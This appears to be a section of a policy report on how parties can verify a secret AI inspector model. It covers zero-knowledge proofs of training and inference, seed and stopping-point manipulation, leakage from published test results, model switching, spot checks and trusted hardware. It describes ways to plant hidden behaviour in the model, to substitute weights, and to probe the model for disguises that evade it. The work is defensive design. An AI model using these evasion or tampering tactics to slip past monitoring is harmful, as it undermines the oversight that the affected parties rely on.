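*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system that avoids this with recursion. The proof for each step also shows that the operator holds a valid proof for all the steps before it, so the last proof covers the whole run. This last proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check, however many steps and records the training involved.

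Producing the proofs is slow. Kaizen took 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image network with 10 million parameters, with 16 images per step. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take about 104 days, and a monthly update could have at most about 2,900 steps. A revised version of the paper also evaluates tree-shaped recursion, which merges proofs in branches and so, in principle, lets several machines prove different steps at once.

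Other early systems covered single steps or simpler models. zkDL can prove a training step of a 16-layer network in under a minute, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that such systems are not efficient for a full run. Garg and co-authors proved the training of logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues estimate from Garg and co-authors' benchmarks that proving 1,000 passes over about 262,000 records would take 145 hours. ZKAudit, by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, extended proofs of training to deep networks.

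### Training only a few weights

A monthly update probably doesn't need to change the whole inspector. LoRA, a common way to adapt language models, leaves a weight matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With B 8 columns wide and A 8 rows high, the program trains only the 65,536 numbers in A and B.

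*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves all three phases of a LoRA step (the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight change) for language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The proof hides the training data, the original weights and the thin matrices. The weight change adds only a fraction of a second to the proving time, but the step is still slow to prove because the forward and backward passes run through the whole model. On the 3-billion-parameter model, a step takes 0.89 seconds without a proof. Proving it takes about 140 times as long, or about 310 times including the commitments.

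*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher speeds and uses recursion to combine the steps into one short proof. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, so its figures need independent confirmation. The table extrapolates from the reported times to 10,000 steps on one machine.

| Source | Model and data per step | Proving one step | 10,000 steps | Checking 10,000 steps |
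|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | image network, 10 million parameters, 16 images | 15 min | 104 days | 0.13 s |
| Liao and colleagues | LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion parameters, one text | 122 s, plus up to 156 s for commitments | 14 to 32 days | 5.2 hours |
| Liao and colleagues | OPT, 13 billion parameters, one text | 249 s, plus up to 554 s for commitments | 29 to 93 days | 10.4 hours |
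| Akgül and colleagues | language model, texts of 2,048 tokens | 17 to 31 s | 2 to 3.6 days | under 0.2 s |

The ranges for Liao and colleagues are wide because most of the weights never change, so the operator may not have to repeat all the commitments at every step. At $3 per GPU-hour, even the upper end would cost only about $2,300 for the smaller model and $6,700 for the larger one. The operator could finish sooner by using more GPUs, because once the training is over it knows the weights at every step and can prove many steps at the same time.

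An update that learns from 10,000 new records therefore looks practical, though nobody seems to have published a complete run of that length. However, the proof covers only the update. Any hidden behaviour already in the starting model might well survive, because LoRA keeps all of the original weights. The companies could reduce this risk by requiring a public starting model that outsiders have studied. The protocol of Akgül and colleagues starts from public weights.

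### Which records did the operator use?

The operator can commit to a dataset with a Merkle tree by hashing every record, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one value, the root, is left. To show that a particular record is in a set of a million, the operator supplies the 20 hashes needed to compute the root from that record.

The operator can prove that a record is absent if it sorts the hashes before building the tree. If a company's record has the hash 500 and two adjacent entries in the list are 480 and 530, the record cannot be in the set. The operator also has to prove that the list is in order, and it can do both in zero knowledge to hide the adjacent entries. A company could use this proof to confirm that its confidential files stayed out of the April update.

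This guarantee is narrow. Changing one comma in a record changes its hash, so the operator could train on a slightly edited copy. The file may also have influenced the March version, from which the April training started.

Proofs of inclusion have a different weakness, because the operator could put a record in the committed set and never train on it. Akgül and colleagues address this by proving how the program selects records for each training step. Their protocol also enforces quotas for each data source, which the twelve companies could use to stop one company's style of work log from dominating the training.

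Sometimes neither side wants to reveal its records. In *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, Sharma (2026) considers a bank that suspects a lender of training a model on stolen customer data. The bank commits to its records before the training, and the lender commits to its own dataset. Without seeing any raw data, an auditor then checks that the lender trained the model correctly on the committed dataset, and checks which entries in that dataset also belong to the bank's set.

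The overlap check adds 4.5 milliseconds and 20 kilobytes per record, so checking 10,000 records would take 45 seconds. In tests on credit card data, it identified every record that came from the bank's set. But the training part handles only linear and logistic regression, and the final weights are public. The lender also commits to its data twice, once for the training proof and once for the overlap check, and the protocol assumes without proof that both commitments contain the same records. A dishonest lender might therefore train on stolen records and submit legitimate ones for the overlap check. Sharma calls closing this gap the highest priority for future work.

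Companies that let the operator train on their records may still want to limit what the inspector can retain about any one record. Differentially private training does this by capping each record's contribution to the gradient and adding random noise. The noise usually makes a model less accurate, so an operator might be tempted to leave it out. *VERIDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) proves the capping, averaging and noise at every step, with proofs of 3 to 4 kilobytes that take 2 to 5 milliseconds to check. Confidential-DPproof, an earlier system for private training, has the verifier help choose the random numbers.

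### A thousand seeds to choose from

Even when the data and the program are fixed, each random seed produces a slightly different inspector. An operator who dislikes a company could train with 1,000 seeds, keep the inspector that is harshest on that company, and truthfully prove that the training followed the agreed procedure.

Tan and colleagues tested how much the choice of seed can change a model's decisions. On each of five datasets, they trained a reference model by logistic regression and another 1,000 models that differed only in the seed. Among test cases on which the reference model was fairly confident (a probability below 0.45 or above 0.55), between 1.5% and 13.5% got the opposite label from at least one of the other models. A single seed would flip far fewer, but an operator that cares about one particular record needs only one seed that flips it. Neural networks may give the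 operator even more choice, because their training can reach many different solutions.

The operator therefore shouldn't choose the seed alone. Deriving the seed from a hash of the operator's commitment to the data wouldn't help, since the operator could retry until it got a seed it liked. Tan and colleagues consider letting the verifier choose, but reject this when there are many verifiers because the operator would have to retrain the model for each one. The twelve companies can avoid this problem by choosing one number together, as they could when selecting test records.

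However, if the companies knew the seed, the data, the program and the starting weights, they could repeat the training and obtain the secret weights. The seed therefore needs a part that only the operator knows:

1. The operator commits to the data, the starting weights and a long random number s.
2. The companies jointly generate another random number r.
3. The operator trains with the seed s + r and proves that it used this sum.

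If at least one company is honest, the operator cannot predict r when it commits to s. The companies never learn s, but they could still train a similar inspector with their own seed if they had the data.

The operator can also choose when to stop training. Kaizen doesn't require the number of steps in advance and produces a valid proof after each step, so a run of 10,000 steps gives the operator 10,000 provable versions to choose from. The companies should fix the number of steps, the learning rate and all other settings before they reveal r.

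They should also allow only one run per update. An operator that disliked the result might claim that a computer had crashed and ask for a new seed. A new seed would be unnecessary, since repeating the run with the old one gives the same weights. As with the tests, a missing proof should count as a failure.

Choosing the data leaves more room for manipulation. Before committing, the operator could try many datasets and look for one that produces the bias it wants with almost any seed. The companies can make this harder by agreeing on a rule for selecting the data, such as "all cases decided last month", instead of approving a list the operator puts together.

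### Proving that the weights are close to the best ones

For some models, Tan and colleagues make the choice of seed almost irrelevant. They don't prove the training at all. They prove that the final weights w are close to w*, the weights with the lowest possible loss on the committed data:

‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / λ

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, and ‖∇L(w)‖ is the size of the gradient at w. The training adds a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. The gradient is zero at the optimum w*, and because of the penalty, its size elsewhere is at least λ times the distance from w*. A gradient of size 0.002 with λ = 0.25 therefore puts w within 0.008 of w*. The operator can prove this bound without knowing w*.

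At distances of up to 0.01, none of 1,000 randomly chosen nearby models changed a label on which the best model was fairly confident. The proofs took between 13 minutes and 4.9 hours. For a dataset similar in size to the one in the 145-hour estimate, proving was about 30 times faster than that estimate. The number of training steps doesn't affect the size of the proofs.

The method requires a convex loss, which has no valleys other than the lowest one. Logistic regression has such a loss, but networks like Kaizen's don't. The method could suit an inspector split into a public language model and a small secret model, if logistic regression is good enough for the secret part.

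### Running the training again

An auditor who has the data, the seed and the starting weights can repeat the training and compare the results. This takes about as much computation as the training itself, which is far less than a proof needs, but the auditor sees all the secrets.

It also works only if the second run gives exactly the same weights. Floating-point training on GPUs usually doesn't give identical weights, because the order of additions varies between runs. If the auditor tolerated small differences, the operator could hide small changes among them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that forcing identical results slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% on a model with seven billion parameters. An operator that trains in integers largely avoids the problem.

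A proposal from June 2026, meant for the largest AI models, combines repeating parts of the training with zero-knowledge proofs. During training, the developer publishes Merkle roots of intermediate results, while the auditor's devices record hashes of the traffic between computers. The auditor later picks some steps and some numbers within them. The developer, not the auditor, repeats those steps and proves that the selected numbers are right, so the data and weights stay secret.

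They give several reasons why this could cost far less than earlier methods:

- The GPUs do the calculations outside the proof, which only has to check the results.
- The proof checks a random sample of the results. With 4,605 numbers, it almost certainly detects an error that affects at least 1% of them.
- Special circuits check a floating-point multiplication and addition with about 90 equations, so the developer can train in its usual arithmetic.

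They estimate that the developer's training costs would rise by 2% to 10%. An earlier estimate they cite put existing methods at about 500,000 times the cost of training. They expect generating the proofs to add a further fraction of a percent of the training budget. None of these totals comes from a working system. They expect a proof of concept within about 36 months and list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a model with at least a million parameters, which they say nobody has demonstrated. Kaizen and zkLoRA have done this in integer arithmetic, so the claim presumably refers to floating-point training.

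Sampling suits the paper's main purpose, enforcing limits on computing power, because a developer that hides a large part of its training has to cheat on many steps. It is less suitable for clause F, because the operator needs only one false step, in which it replaces the weights with ones it trained elsewhere. If the auditor checked 100 of 10,000 steps at random, it would miss that step 99% of the time. For a small update, proving every step is safer and, at the speeds Liao and colleagues report, probably practical.

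### Does "trained as agreed" mean "behaves as agreed"?

A proof of training shows that the update is likely to be good only if the agreed method and data reliably produce good inspectors. Suppose 95% of seeds produce an inspector that meets clause B. If nobody chose the seed, the April version has a 95% chance of meeting the clause. An operator that wanted a bad inspector and could try 100 seeds would find one more than 99% of the time. So a proof of training can make the update as reliable as the method, but no more reliable.

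The companies could measure the method's reliability before agreeing to it. They could run it with 20 different seeds on records they are willing to share, then test each resulting inspector. If several produced too many false accusations, a proof that the operator followed the method would be of little use.

Faithful training also reproduces faults in the data. If the reviewers who labelled the records distrusted terse work logs, the inspector would probably learn to distrust them too, and the operator could still prove clause F.

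Clause F is most useful against the deliberate tampering that tests are least likely to find. If the starting model is sound and nobody controls the seed, the operator has to plant hidden behaviour through the training data. For example, to make the inspector accuse anyone who mentions an unreleased product, the operator would probably need lawful records that mention such products but are labelled "violation". A reviewer can spot these records much more easily than a hidden rule in billions of weights, provided the companies have agreed on someone who may read the data.

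## Does the inspector stay secret once properties are proved?

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about the weights except that the statement is true, but the statement can reveal a lot. In Liang and colleagues' system, the statement includes the architecture, the formula for the score, every test record and the score. Only the weights and intermediate values stay hidden. Zhong and colleagues' system, PANDA, discloses a similar amount.

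After a year of updates, the twelve companies would know:

- the specification, and so also what it leaves out
- the architecture, including how many tokens the inspector reads at once
- the date of each update and of each failed attempt
- the result of each test
- possibly the test records

Even the dates help a company that has found a way around the March version. It knows that its method will work until the next update, and it learns from a failed test that the March version will stay in use for longer. The operator could hide the dates by publishing a new commitment every week, whether or not the weights had changed, because two commitments to the same weights look unrelated if their random numbers differ. But it would also have to repeat the tests every week, each with thousands of fresh records. That seems like a lot of work to hide a date, especially since companies already learn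 a great deal from everyday verdicts, and no proof prevents that.

### Three ways to publish a test

Suppose the operator tests the April version on 2,995 lawful records. It can publish every verdict, the number of false accusations, or only whether the update passed. The table shows the maximum number of bits each option could reveal (one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question).

| What the operator publishes | Possible results | Information, at most |
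|---|---|---|
| every verdict | 2²⁹⁹⁵ | 2,995 bits |
| the number of false accusations | 2,996 | 11.5 bits |
| "at or below 0.1%", or not | 2 | 1 bit |

The first option gives the companies 2,995 labelled examples, which they could use to train an imitation of the inspector and practise on it. The third reveals just as much if the test allows no false accusations, because a pass then means that every verdict was "none". A test with 10,000 records and four permitted accusations doesn't reveal which records the inspector flagged, if any, but a company that guessed "none" for a random record would be right at least 99.96% of the time.

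The operator can safely publish more about its tests on lawful records than about its tests on known violations, because everyone expects the inspector to clear nearly all lawful records. If the inspector missed one of 93 violations, which the test permits, a list of verdicts would show every company which violation got through. Exact totals could also help a company decide when to cheat, since a rise in missed violations from one month to the next would show when breaking the rules was safest.

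Existing protocols differ in how much of the result they reveal. The protocol that Luck and colleagues recommend outputs a single bit, pass or fail. In Liang and colleagues' protocol, the auditor sets a range of acceptable scores, but the operator still publishes the exact score. The operator could instead keep the score secret and use a range check to prove that it is acceptable.

### Working out single verdicts from totals

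If the inspector flags three records in a set, and four after someone adds a record, it must have flagged the new one. Sound proofs make this inference more reliable because they guarantee that both totals are exact.

A company can even learn more verdicts than it gets totals. Take four records, a, b, c and d, and suppose the operator publishes these results:

- a, b and d: 2 accusations
- a, c and d: 1 accusation
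- b, c and d: 2 accusations

The three totals add up to 5. This sum counts a, b and c twice each and d three times, so it can be odd only if the inspector flagged d. Subtracting d from each total leaves 1 for a and b, 0 for a and c, and 1 for b and c. The inspector therefore flagged b and cleared a and c.

Publishing only "pass" or "fail" doesn't prevent this if a company can choose the sets. Suppose the test passes if the inspector flags at most four records. The company submits four records it knows the inspector flags, plus one it wants to know about. The test then passes only if the inspector clears the fifth record.

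Other scores can reveal more than a count. Liang and colleagues let the auditor choose the scoring formula, and their examples include a loss, which depends on how much probability the model gives to the right answer. A loss for a single record would show how close the inspector came to the opposite verdict. The company could then edit the record and see whether the edit moved the inspector closer to that verdict. If the secret part of the inspector were a logistic regression with 20 inputs, 21 exact probabilities would normally be enough to solve for all its weights.

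Subtraction works only if both totals are for the same weights, so the simplest remedy is to allow one test per update. But if a company disputed one record's label and the operator published a corrected total without that record, anyone could work out the verdict on it. It would be better to publish only whether the update still passes, though a change in that result would also reveal the verdict.

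Using fresh records for each update keeps the operator from training on the test. It also helps keep the inspector secret, because with reused records the companies could compare how successive versions treated the same cases and learn what retraining had changed.

### Who may choose the test records?

Luck and colleagues prove that their protocol keeps the model secret from an auditor who follows the rules, which include drawing the test cases at random. They add that a stronger type of proof would extend this to an auditor who breaks the rules. But even a perfect proof reveals its result, and a party that picks the records can choose which question that result answers.

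Suppose a company writes 20 lawful-looking records, each hiding a violation in a different way. If it could submit them as test records and see the verdicts, it would learn which disguises fool the April version before that version had judged anyone. This danger is hard to deal with because honest companies also have good reasons to submit their own records, such as checking that mentioning an unreleased product doesn't lead to an accusation.

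As a compromise, each company could submit a few records, but only after reviewers have confirmed that the records are lawful. A cheat would then have to show its disguises to the reviewers, and any that they saw through could become training examples for the next update. Disguises that also fooled the reviewers would get through. The operator could limit what a cheat learns by publishing one result for all the hand-picked records together, but if that result were a pass with no accusations, the cheat would still learn that every one of its disguises had worked.

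For the main test, drawing records at random from a sealed pool is safer, because no company can choose the questions. Not every company needs to read the records, either. A third party, such as a regulator, could hold them and show them only to the operator.

Liang and colleagues' protocol requires whoever checks the proof to have the test records, so the third party would have to check it. Luck and colleagues mention that an auditor can sign the commitment to a model, so the companies would know which model had passed. The companies would have to trust this auditor to choose fair records, check the proof honestly and not leak the records early, but the auditor would never see the weights. Alternatively, the operator could prove the result for committed records. All twelve companies could then check the proof themselves without reading the records, and would need to trust the third party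 only to choose the records and keep them secret.

### What the proved clauses tell a cheat

Clauses A and D reveal almost nothing if public first and last steps guarantee them, because the companies can already see those steps. A cheat learns from clause B that the inspector rarely makes accusations when records are lawful, which doesn't help it hide a violation.

Clause E can reveal more. For the record (0.6, 0.2), the toy inspector from the discussion of robustness still outputs "violation" if both inputs change by up to 0.1. A company with this certificate knows that edits within that range won't clear the record. If the operator instead published the largest change that CROWN could certify, just under 0.125, the company would know to try only larger edits. The verdict first changes at about 0.167, for example at (0.43, 0.03). The operator should therefore certify one agreed distance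 for every record, not the largest it can prove. For the same reason, it should prove only that the score stays on the right side of the threshold, not by how much.

A certificate around a cleared record can show a company which violations the inspector would miss. Suppose a rule applies to training runs above an agreed size, and a company reports a run 0.5% below the limit. If a proof shows that the verdict stays "none" when the size changes by up to 1%, the company learns that it could exceed the limit by almost 0.5% without being accused. This problem doesn't arise if clause E covers only harmless changes, such as a new date format, because the certified region then contains no violations.

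A missing certificate can also reveal information. If CROWN certifies nearly every record for a network, as it did with handwritten digits, a missing certificate suggests that the verdict may be easy to change. A missing certificate reveals almost nothing in the bot-detection task, where CROWN certified 3 of 100 texts.

From clause C, companies learn that old precedents still hold, which honest companies want to know. It helps a cheat only if the list includes a violation that an earlier version wrongly cleared, because the cheat can then safely repeat it. Reviewers should check the list for such mistakes before the operator commits to repeating them. A broader test of clause C could show that the March and April versions agree on 99% of randomly drawn records. A cheat couldn't conclude from this that its tricks still work, because such tricks probably make up a tiny share of ordinary records.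 The April version could catch every one of them and still agree with the March version on 99% of records.

Clause F may reveal the most, because a company that had the agreed data could train a similar inspector and look for records that fool it. Many of those records would probably fool the real inspector too. To keep the inspector secret, the operator has to withhold at least some of the training data from the companies, even if reviewers are allowed to read it.

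### Are the weights a good secret?

Cryptographers are generally suspicious of secret designs. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the system, as long as the key stayed secret. One reason is that a leaked design is much harder to replace than a leaked key. Another is that outsiders can look for flaws in a public design.

Under this principle, the inspector's architecture, specification and training method can be public while its weights act as the key, but weights make a poor key. Every verdict reveals a little about them, whereas a good cipher reveals practically nothing about its key however often people use it. Once a cipher key is replaced, the old one can't read new messages, but an attack on March's inspector may well work on April's because both learned from similar data. The companies and the operator should therefore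 expect the secrecy to weaken over time, and choose rules and penalties that would still be tolerable if the weights leaked.

### The Federal Reserve's secret models

The US Federal Reserve has faced a similar choice. Every year it uses its own models to estimate how well the capital of large banks would hold up in a severe recession, and the results help determine how much capital each bank must hold. For years it described these models only in broad terms. Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, quote Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, warning in 2016 that "full disclosure would permit firms to game the system". They also note the banks' complaint that they could prepare as well as possible and still face an unexpected and costly test failure.

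In their mathematical model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis. The regulator has only a rough estimate, and fails a bank that holds the risky asset if the estimate is below a threshold. The bank likes risk more than society does. If it knows it will pass, it buys the risky asset even when the asset is bad for society.

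Secrecy makes the bank more careful. Suppose it would gain 0.66 from a bad asset if the asset passed and lose 1 if it failed. Without knowing the estimate, the bank buys only if it thinks the asset has more than a 60% chance of passing. But secrecy can also deter it from buying a good asset. If the gain would be 0.76, the bank needs at least a 57% chance of passing, so it stays away if it thinks the chance is 50%. Similarly, a company might avoid a lawful project because its work logs could look suspicious to a secret inspector.

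Leitner and Williams find that secrecy is always better than full disclosure if the regulator can choose the threshold, since an easier test removes the excess caution. Full disclosure can be better if the regulator has to apply one threshold to very different banks. This exception may well fit the inspector, which applies the same weights to twelve companies. A proved clause B would help, because companies would know that ordinary lawful records are safe without learning which violations the inspector misses.

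Partial disclosure, such as announcing only whether the regulator's estimate is above or below a cutoff, can be better still. Leitner and Williams (2023), in the published version of *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, say that some disclosure may be optimal if banks have a high appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls are not very costly. But the regulator must be able to commit to its disclosure rule. A zero-knowledge proof might make that commitment credible, since the operator could prove that each announcement followed from the committed model by the agreed rule.

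The 2020 version also warns that showing how the Fed's models treat hypothetical loan portfolios could make banks' holdings more alike. Publishing test records might likewise make companies' work logs more alike. If all twelve companies copied the phrasing of records that had passed, the inspector would learn less from their logs about what they were doing.

### From secrecy to disclosure

The Fed has since moved towards disclosure. According to Hintze (2026), a 2024 lawsuit over its opaque models helped cause the change. The Federal Reserve Board's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed publishing full documentation of the models every year and inviting comments before any material change. The Board argued that banks could then plan their capital better and might lend more. Governor Stephen Miran made an argument much like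 Kerckhoffs's, saying in a statement quoted by American Banker that the test had "not yet faced the rigorous testing that disclosure and public comment will provide".

The Federal Reserve Board (2026) finalised the changes on 30 September 2026. Campbell's (2026) *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* reports that the vote was 6 to 1. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* describes the final rules as largely similar to the proposal. It also reports that Governor Michael Barr objected that the changes would significantly weaken the test and leave it unable to assess the largest banks' capital effectively. The rules set the models for the 2027 test, so it is too early to tell whether Barr or the majority is right.

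The Fed's decision supports publishing the inspector's specification more than it supports publishing its weights. Bank economists can read a loss model's documentation, see how it treats mortgages, and object if they think it is wrong. A company that received the inspector's billions of weights could do little of this, but it could use them to search automatically for records that fool the inspector.

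Miran's argument still applies to the weights, because outside researchers might find faults that the agreed tests miss. The operator could publish each version's weights a year after retiring it, much as a judge's seal on a surveillance order eventually expires. Anyone could then check the weights against the original commitment, and a company that had suspected bias could investigate. However, attacks developed on the old version might still work on the current one. The operator could measure this risk before publishing the weights by developing such attacks and trying them on the current version. It would also have to consider what the old weights might reveal about the companies' records.

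### The right to know the standard

People who face penalties have a strong claim to know the rules in advance, but a weaker claim to know how violations will be detected. A driver should be able to learn the speed limit, but the police don't have to announce where they will measure speed. On this view, the twelve companies can demand the rules and the specification, while the operator may keep the weights secret.

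The distinction is less clear if the rules contain words like "reasonable". If the inspector's verdict is final, "reasonable" means whatever the inspector accepts, so its weights become part of the rule, and the companies can't read them. The stress test had a similar problem, because the models' output helped set the banks' capital requirements directly. A proof that the inspector meets clauses A to G doesn't solve this problem with the inspector, because many inspectors with different standards for what is reasonable could meet all seven.

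A company has a much weaker claim to see the inspector's weights if a verdict of "violation" only starts an investigation. Human reviewers would then decide the case under the published rules and give reasons that the company could challenge. Other companies could also learn from these decisions what "reasonable" means, which would be hard to learn even from a full copy of the weights.

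## How can a party know that the proved model is the one judging it?

Suppose the April version has passed every test, and on Tuesday a company receives a verdict of "violation". The proofs concern the weights behind April's commitment, but the operator may have used other weights on Tuesday, such as an older version or one it trained to be hard on this company. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) calls this a model switching attack. To rule it out, the companies need a way to tie each verdict to the commitment.

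### A proof with every verdict

A proof of inference shows that the proved model produced a single verdict, as long as the accused company checks that the proof refers to the commitment that passed the tests.

The company also has to check that this commitment was in force on Tuesday. The March version has a valid commitment too, and an operator who could choose between the two might judge each record with whichever version was harsher on it. The companies therefore need a public log of the date and time each version takes over.

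If the tests and the daily verdicts use different proof systems, they may also use different kinds of commitment. In that case, the operator has to prove once per update that both commitments contain the same weights.

With FlashProve, one GPU could keep up with about 280,000 verdicts a month, or 23,000 per company. Liang and colleagues estimated 131 seconds per verdict for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, the same work would need about 14 GPUs and cost about $31,000 a month. Twelve companies can probably afford that, but an inspector that judged many millions of records might need a cheaper method.

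### Proofs for a random share of verdicts

The operator could instead commit to every record and verdict, and prove only the verdicts that the companies draw at random afterwards. Suppose that on 5% of a company's records it reported something other than the April version's verdict. One random check would miss this 95% of the time, but 100 checks would catch it with a probability of

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

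The companies should draw 100 verdicts from each company rather than 100 in all. If the operator cheated only one company, the false verdicts would make up 0.4% of the total, and 100 checks across all twelve companies would have only a 34% chance of finding one.

The 5% also counts only the verdicts that changed. If the operator used another model and it agreed with the April version on a record, the operator could still prove that verdict with the April weights. Because an inspector returns "none" for almost every record, a hostile replacement might change only one verdict in 1,000, and 100 checks would then detect it about 10% of the time. They would almost certainly miss a single false accusation among 23,000 verdicts.

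It is therefore better to require a proof for every "violation" and to check a random sample of the "none" verdicts. There should be few accusations to prove, and no company would have to rely on a random check to expose a false one. The operator could still protect a friend by changing real violations to "none". If it did this to 20 violations among 23,000 verdicts, the companies would need about 3,200 checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

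*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduced random checks for commercial chatbots, whose providers may be tempted to replace an expensive model with a cheaper one. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer, waits for the answer, then reveals itself and demands a proof. With every answer, the provider must commit to the scores from which the model chose each word. Keeping these records slows the service by about 1% at most.

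Chatbots run in floating point, so even an honest provider cannot reproduce its scores exactly. The proof therefore measures how far the recorded scores are from those of the full-precision model, and the auditor flags an answer if too many of its scores are far off. In tests, this check caught between 42% and 99% of answers from a smaller substitute model. When the provider ran the right model with 8-bit numbers, the check caught as few as 1.3% of answers. If each check caught a false verdict only 40% of the time, the 99.4% above would fall to 87%. An inspector that runs in integers avoids this loss.

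The bigger difference is motive. Guo and colleagues assume that the provider cheats to save money, on at least 10% of requests, and they exclude attacks that take extra computation. The inspector's operator might pay for extra computation to harm a company. It could run both models, commit to the April version's scores, and report the other model's verdicts. It would pass every check on which the two models agreed.

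They also tested only smaller substitutes, while the companies have more reason to worry about a retrained model of the same size. Some evidence suggests that scores would reveal such a model. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, a single step of further training changed a model's scores by at least 43 times as much as rounding did. The paper's method hides test words in an encrypted prompt and compares the scores with a table of correct ones. It is poorly suited to a secret inspector because it assumes that the weights are public and that the provider cannot read the prompt.

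### Receipts for live records

In Franzese and colleagues' system, random checks are part of a longer protocol. It was designed for services such as lending, where the provider has to show that it treats two groups of clients fairly:

1. The client signs its query and sends it to the provider.
2. The provider signs the query together with its answer and sends them back.
3. The client sends an auditor a hash of both, which hides their contents.
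4. Later, the provider proves in zero knowledge that the two groups' rates of favourable decisions differ by no more than an agreed limit.
5. The auditor draws the same number of queries from each group. For each, the provider proves that the committed model gave the answer and that the query and answer match the client's hash.

The first three steps take about a quarter of a second. If a hash doesn't match later, the signatures show which side is lying.

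This would give each inspected company a receipt for every record. The operator couldn't change a verdict afterwards or claim that the record said something else. The comparison in the fourth step also covers all live records, so the operator can't pass by doing well on an unusually easy test set. In Luck and colleagues' review, only three of nine schemes, including this one, withstood a provider preparing its data for the audit, although the two papers appear to share an author.

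If a dishonest provider shifts the measured difference between the groups by ε, then ν checks per group catch it with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

The formula halves ε because the provider could split the shift between the two groups. With 3,800 checks per group, a shift of one percentage point goes undetected with a probability of about 5 in a billion. But the inspector's entire limit on false accusations is 0.1 percentage points, and a shift of that size could go undetected up to 15% of the time.

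### Prompts, filters and people

A language model's answer depends on its entire input. If the operator inserted "this company has broken the rules before" ahead of the record, the April weights might produce a harsher verdict, and the proof would still be valid. The proved statement therefore has to cover the whole input, for example an agreed public prompt followed by the record and nothing else.

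It also has to fix how the operator cuts a long log into pages. Otherwise, the operator might try several cuts and keep the verdicts it liked.

A filter may also change the verdict after it leaves the model. Ansari found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all offer or operate filters between their models and users, which can block or alter what a model writes. An inspector's operator could install one that changed "violation" to "none" for a favoured company. To guard against this, the companies can treat a verdict as valid only if it exactly matches the proved program's output. A random check would then expose the filter just as it would expose a different model.

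A proof about the model doesn't show what people do with its verdict. An official might drop the case against one company after a proved "violation" and investigate another despite a proved "none". If the operator published how many proved violations led to an investigation, broken down by company, the other companies could at least notice that one company's cases kept being dropped.

### Were the records genuine?

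A company could write a harmless log for the inspector and keep the real one elsewhere, a weakness the surveillance ledger shares. Franzese and colleagues assume that clients don't falsify their queries, and rely on outside mechanisms, such as legal liability, to keep loan applicants honest. They also assume that provider, auditor and clients don't collude. Both assumptions are harder to justify for an inspector, whose main purpose is to catch companies with something to hide.

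Software could make logs harder to falsify by numbering each entry and publishing its hash as soon as someone writes it, so that later changes and missing entries would show. An entry could still be false when it is written, so the parties also need evidence from somebody with different interests. If a company reports a small training run, for instance, its cloud provider's bill can show whether it paid for a large one. A company that owns its computers has no such bill, so inspectors may have to visit or install measuring devices.

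These problems remain whichever method ties the verdict to the model, so they don't favour zero-knowledge proofs over the alternatives.

### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware is a processor that isolates a program and signs a statement identifying it. The operator would load the inspector's program and weights, and the processor would hash them and sign the hash with a key from its manufacturer. The company could then compare the signed hash with the approved version's hash. With some extra software, the processor could also sign each verdict together with a hash of the record.

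Using trusted hardware takes far less computation than a proof. Guo and colleagues cite an overhead of about 20% on an H100. Their own prototype also uses trusted hardware, rerunning the model on an isolated CPU instead of producing a zero-knowledge proof. The rerun takes 400 to 900 times as long as the ordinary GPU run.

Trusted hardware could also handle the rest of the specification. For clause B, the operator would load the weights and the companies would load sealed test records. The processor would run an agreed test program and sign the score, and neither side would see the other's secrets. For clause F, the processor could run the training in the same way. Neither task would require turning the network into equations or giving up floating point.

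Ansari rates this kind of signed inference as "near-term", roughly two to three years away. None of the four providers he studied offers it through its ordinary inference service, which he attributes to product decisions, not to missing technology. He estimates that certificates tying each output to its input and weights are five to ten years away. An operator with a single dedicated inspector might manage sooner, because suitable processors are already on sale.

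The signature is only as trustworthy as the processor. In 2025, researchers published attacks that work against trusted hardware from more than one manufacturer if the attacker can physically tamper with the machine. The inspector's operator would normally have that access. The companies could put the machine in a building they guard jointly, but then the operator would have to worry about one of them extracting the weights.

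### Cheap checks that reveal some weights

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) replaces the full proof with a spot check inside the network. The operator commits to every number the network computed to produce its verdict. The checker picks one number in the output and asks for the numbers and weights that went into it. If the calculation is right, the checker picks one of those numbers at random and repeats the check one layer back, until it reaches the record.

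Starting from the output matters because two similar models often differ little in their early layers, so a check at a random place in the network might miss the difference.

With this scheme, the operator needed 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the intermediate numbers for Llama-2-7B, while zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to produce a proof for the same model on the same machine. But one check uses about 3 megabytes of data, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM's proof.

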